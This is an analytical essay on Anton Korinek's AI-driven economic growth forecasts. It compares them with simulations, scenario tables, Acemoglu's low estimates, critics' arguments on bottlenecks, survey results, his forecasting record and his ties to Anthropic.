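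In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, a singularity arrives within six years if AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. That is slower than the "as little as three years" that Korinek mentioned to Cole. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, adds that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has suffered much less from diminishing returns.

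The other paper is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from the Anthropic Institute. Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for 2030 and give none of them a probability. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
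|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
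| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest result is only slightly above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. All three scenarios start from the same figures for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14% of tasks and people used it for roughly a tenth of that work. They diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current economic data can't show which path the economy is on.

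The direct effect on total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, is roughly the product of the labour share, the values in the table's first two rows and the logarithm of the productivity gain. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more because AI makes capital more profitable, which attracts investment.

Research adds very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The main reason is that AI helps research only by making the economy richer, which increases the research budget. If GDP is 5% higher, the budget is 5% higher too, and productivity growth of 1% a year rises to at most 1.05%. Ideas also take decades to accumulate, and new ones become harder to find.

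Davidson and colleagues model recursive self-improvement directly. Korinek and colleagues instead choose in advance how capable AI will become, and they say the gains from self-improvement are "hard-coded" into that choice. According to Anthropic's online guide to the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Much of the effect of automated AI research is therefore already in the assumptions about AI's abilities. The 0.6% covers only the rest, so it is very weak evidence against an explosion. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound", and Anthropic reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

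The papers also treat bottlenecks differently. In the six-year simulation, a growing supply of AI work can always make up for slower growth in human work. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are complements, so the work AI can't do holds the economy back. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important and show that explosive growth can still happen if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but their six-year figure leaves bottlenecks out. Their simulation shows that an explosion is possible under favourable assumptions, but it can't be used to predict when one would happen, because nobody knows when AI will be able to do all software research.

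### Who gets the money in the extreme scenario

In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is about 32% higher than it would have been without AI, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI, and the owners of capital receive all the extra income.

That total does not show the large shift in income between workers. In the model, everyone earns the same wage before AI arrives, so it is possible to estimate who gets what if output without AI is set at 100.

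| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | 40.0 | 72.6 |
| Cognitive workers | 37.4 | 25.8 |
| Other workers | 22.6 | 34.0 |
| Total | 100.0 | 132.4 |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages are 11.5% below the path without AI, cognitive employment is 21.5% lower than in mid-2026, and almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Other wages are 34% higher, because demand for work such as nursing and construction rises as the economy gets richer, and AI does not do that work. This is a major difference from Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, in which machines eventually do the physical work too. Wage gains for physical workers such as electricians therefore depend on robots not improving quickly.

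Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income. That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They acknowledge that no transfers on this scale have been made before in response to technological change.

The near-zero change in total labour income in the extreme scenario is partly a coincidence. As in Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment, the outcome depends on how quickly the economy can add capital, such as data centres, and here the two effects nearly offset each other. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns. If it grows by only 1%, their results imply that total labour income ends up about 17% below the path without AI. If investors supply unlimited capital at the usual return, it ends up about 17% above that path.

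Compensating workers can also be much harder when AI is less capable. In one variation, AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario but as disruptive as in the extreme one, and capital grows slowly. GDP rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new kind of job. They then ran the answers through the model instead of asking respondents to predict GDP.

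The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6%. Respondents disagreed widely. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. While 39% thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, 40% said it never would be. The GDP figure is based only on the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. It shows what their beliefs would imply if the model were right, so it is not independent support for the substantial scenario.

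## Where other economists disagree, and what the evidence shows

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Many sceptics at the low end agree with Korinek that AI is important. They disagree with him about whether to reason from today's AI or from its rate of improvement, how far physical work and slow institutions will limit growth, and how soon AI will automate AI research.

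### Today's AI or its trajectory

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, made the best-known low estimate in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the saving on each. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the main inputs:

- AI could do or help with about 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
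- Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task. Labour is about 57% of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. He expects smaller savings where the right decision depends heavily on context, so his estimate falls below 0.53%.

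Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07% a year to total factor productivity. Korinek, speaking to Clearer Thinking, gave the figure as the gain in GDP, which would be larger because higher productivity attracts extra investment. If capital grows in step with output, the gain in GDP is roughly the productivity gain divided by the labour share. With a labour share of 60%, that is 0.12% a year, or 1.2% over ten years. Korinek therefore understated the GDP gain that Acemoglu's estimate implies, but he was right that it is tiny.

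Korinek's own forecast uses the same kind of multiplication. In *Machines of mind* (2023), Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that generative AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work was about 60% of the economy.

| | Acemoglu | Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 60% |
| Gain where AI is used | 15.4% | 30% |
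| Total gain over ten years | 0.71% | 18% |
| Gain per year | 0.07% | 1.7% |

In April 2026, Korinek recalled the forecast as 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade, which compounds to 16%. That is close to the article's 18%, but the article's 1.5% is the Congressional Budget Office's projection of productivity growth without the AI boost. The article's timeframe for the gain was "a decade or two", and over two decades it would be only 0.8 points a year. In a second projection, faster innovation adds another point to annual growth, and output nearly doubles in 20 years instead of rising by a third.

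The two totals differ by a factor of 25. The share of the economy affected accounts for a factor of 13 and the gain per task for a factor of about two, so most of the dispute is about how widely firms will use AI.

Both shares are open to challenge. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from language models. Cunningham reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times his result. Korinek himself said in April 2026 that purely cognitive work is only 10 to 20% of the economy. If AI helped with nothing else, his 2023 formula would give 3 to 6% instead of 18%.

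Korinek grants that Acemoglu's estimate was fair for the systems of 2024. His main reply is that the speed of AI's improvement matters more than what it can do at any one moment.

Acemoglu answers that better technology can take decades to become useful. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu (2026) republished in Chinese, he gives the example of the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. It was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from it for two decades because of a corporate takeover, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. He still expects AI to be able to fully take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years.

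Acemoglu also doubts that AI is heading where the labs think. In posts that the economist Joshua Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he accepts that current models have "impressive capabilities" and that AI may be transformative. But he suspects that the labs are building "distorted intelligence", which pursues its training targets in unintended ways and becomes more likely to fail as people demand more of it. Gans replies that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. Unreliability also reduces productivity gains, because a firm that has to check everything an AI produces saves much less.

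### Physical work and slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of that transformation to depend on how fast people and organisations change. Their view of AI's importance is close to Korinek's, but they differ widely from him on how fast it could change the economy.

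Kapoor and his co-authors use the example of medicine, according to Neely (2026) in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, an AI that discovered it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and a smarter AI could not cut it further without changing the trials. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore want to reform institutions rather than just wait for them to catch up.

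Korinek accepts much of this. He told Clearer Thinking that double-digit growth would require robots as well as software, and that slow adoption would cause a "medium delay" rather than a small one. He also pointed out that hospitals still need radiologists, about 11 years after Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. Even a perfect AI radiologist would face regulations, liability questions and patients who want to talk to a person.

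Korinek replies that AI could help remove the delay. New technology spreads faster when firms have skilled workers to install it, and AI agents could do that work. This is plausible for rewriting software or training staff, but less convincing for drug trials, where the delay comes from waiting to see what happens to patients.

*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, his survey with Philip Trammell, also supports part of the objection. It concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but automating research without also fully automating production might not. Bottlenecks would benefit workers, however. Korinek notes that if a person had to give final approval to every machine's output before anyone could use it, that approval would become extremely valuable.

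### Automating AI research

By April 2026 Korinek thought AI systems were close to improving themselves. He told Clearer Thinking that they were closest in software, and that automating both software research and chip design would speed up growth more than automating software research alone.

AI speeds up programming. In a 2022 study by Kalliamvakou that Baily and colleagues cite, software engineers coded up to twice as fast with the AI tool Codex. But helping a programmer is different from doing research alone, and partial automation has limited effects. If AI did the work that takes up half of a researcher's hours and a person still had to do the rest, research would go at most twice as fast.

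In the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does all software research. A tool that makes programmers faster does much less than that. Kapoor and colleagues say that society still needs evidence on the prospects of self-improvement, among other matters.

Korinek himself thinks the best argument against a growth explosion is that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. A much smarter system might cost far more to build, yet solve some problems only a little better and still be unable to "perform magic". His intuition is that the returns stay high, but he offered no measurement of them.

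### How economists have responded

Korinek says that colleagues have often called his growth projections crazy. One famous economist told him that history is a better guide to the future than science fiction. Korinek agrees that history is usually a good guide in economics, but replies that he is extrapolating measured trends in technology.

Participants in the National Bureau of Economic Research's September 2025 workshop took those trends seriously. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI* starts from the AI labs' prediction that systems could match people in nearly all cognitive work within a decade. Most economists still think rapid progress is unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress by 2030.

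The survey also shows that doubts about the technology explain only part of their caution. The median respondent among economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, expert forecasters and the public expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Yet the median growth forecast in the survey's working paper is 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% that government and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run.

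Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups begin with different beliefs. For example, an economist might give a growth explosion a 1% chance and a technologist might give it 30%. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the economist should move to about 5% and the technologist to about 68%, which widens the gap between them in percentage points.

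The economists' 14% probability is still high enough to justify Korinek's scenario planning. In November 2023, he estimated at least a 10% chance of AGI within five years and considered that enough to warrant preparation, although his scenario differs from the one the economists assessed.

Economists' views seem to be shifting. In April 2026 Tom Chivers relayed in Semafor a New York Times report that economists were starting to take seriously the possibility that AI could disrupt the job market. In July Korinek, Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal organised an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Forbes, 2026). The letter also calls on economists to help steer AI towards complementing people, an idea Korinek and Stiglitz had promoted since at least 2020. But three of the four organisers had also run the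 NBER project, and people can sign a letter about what AI "could" do without changing their forecasts.

### How his economic forecasts have done

Few of Korinek's economic forecasts have both a number and a date.

| Forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI adds 18% to output over ten years | May 2023 | Behind an even pace, but open until 2033 |
| Millions of knowledge workers become far more productive "within a few years, if not sooner" | May 2023 | Little sign of it in most companies' results |
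| AGI within five years, with an early collapse in wages | December 2023, at more than 10% | The economy is not close to this path |
| AI could cut demand for call-centre agents by 90% | April 2026 | Cannot be scored, because he gave no date |

An even pace would have added about 5% to output by mid-2026. The level of AI use that Korinek and colleagues took as the mid-2026 starting point for their scenarios implies far less. Even with the large productivity gain from their extreme scenario, that level of use would directly raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7%.

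Korinek said in April 2026 that many companies report adopting AI but that their productivity and profits do not show it. Acemoglu likewise finds no sign of AI's progress in the productivity statistics. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek warned in 2023 that the gains would take time, because firms first have to reorganise and train people. They also argued that statisticians often measure cognitive work by the hours that go into it, which hides any improvement. Both points are reasonable, but they make the forecast hard to prove wrong before the 2030s. Even a rise in productivity would need to be interpreted carefully, since Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that AI must first make up for the fading gains from earlier information technology.

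Present evidence from call centres falls far short of the larger claims. In a study that the 2023 article cites, AI made operators 14% more productive. If the number of calls stayed the same, 88 operators could do the work of 100. Korinek's 90% reduction assumes instead that AI handles most calls alone and passes the difficult ones to a person.

There is a simpler explanation for why wages are not following the predicted path to collapse. Korinek and Suh assume that firms use machines as soon as the machines can do a task, so their model leaves out the slow adoption that Korinek's critics emphasise.

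The 2023 productivity forecast was not unusual for its time. According to Cunningham, Goldman Sachs had just predicted that generative AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade once most businesses used it. The two forecasts were not independent, since Korinek and his co-authors had read the Goldman report and called its estimate for the world economy reasonable. Most of the later estimates on Cunningham's list are lower, including 0.15 percentage points a year from the Penn Wharton Budget Model in 2025.

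### Working for an AI developer

Korinek's job at Anthropic does not make his models wrong. Other economists can check the equations and change the assumptions, and he had reached his main conclusions before he joined. The scenarios he published there include one close to Acemoglu's estimate, and he assigned no probability to the extreme one. A company that only wanted to advertise its technology would have little reason to publish the finding that AI adds almost nothing to the stock of ideas by 2030.

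Korinek's job matters more for judgements that outsiders cannot check, such as how close AI is to improving itself. His access to inside information makes these judgements more credible, but his employer's stake in the answer makes them less so. His employer can also influence which questions he studies, even if it leaves the answers to him. Acemoglu's complaint that AI leaders' interests differ from those of ordinary workers applies here, and a reader can reasonably give Korinek's published calculations more weight than his remarks about timing.

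Some critics also have a stake in the debate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan presented their views on bottlenecks while launching a non-profit to study the subject, and Gans acknowledges that his AI start-up biases him against strict limits on the technology.
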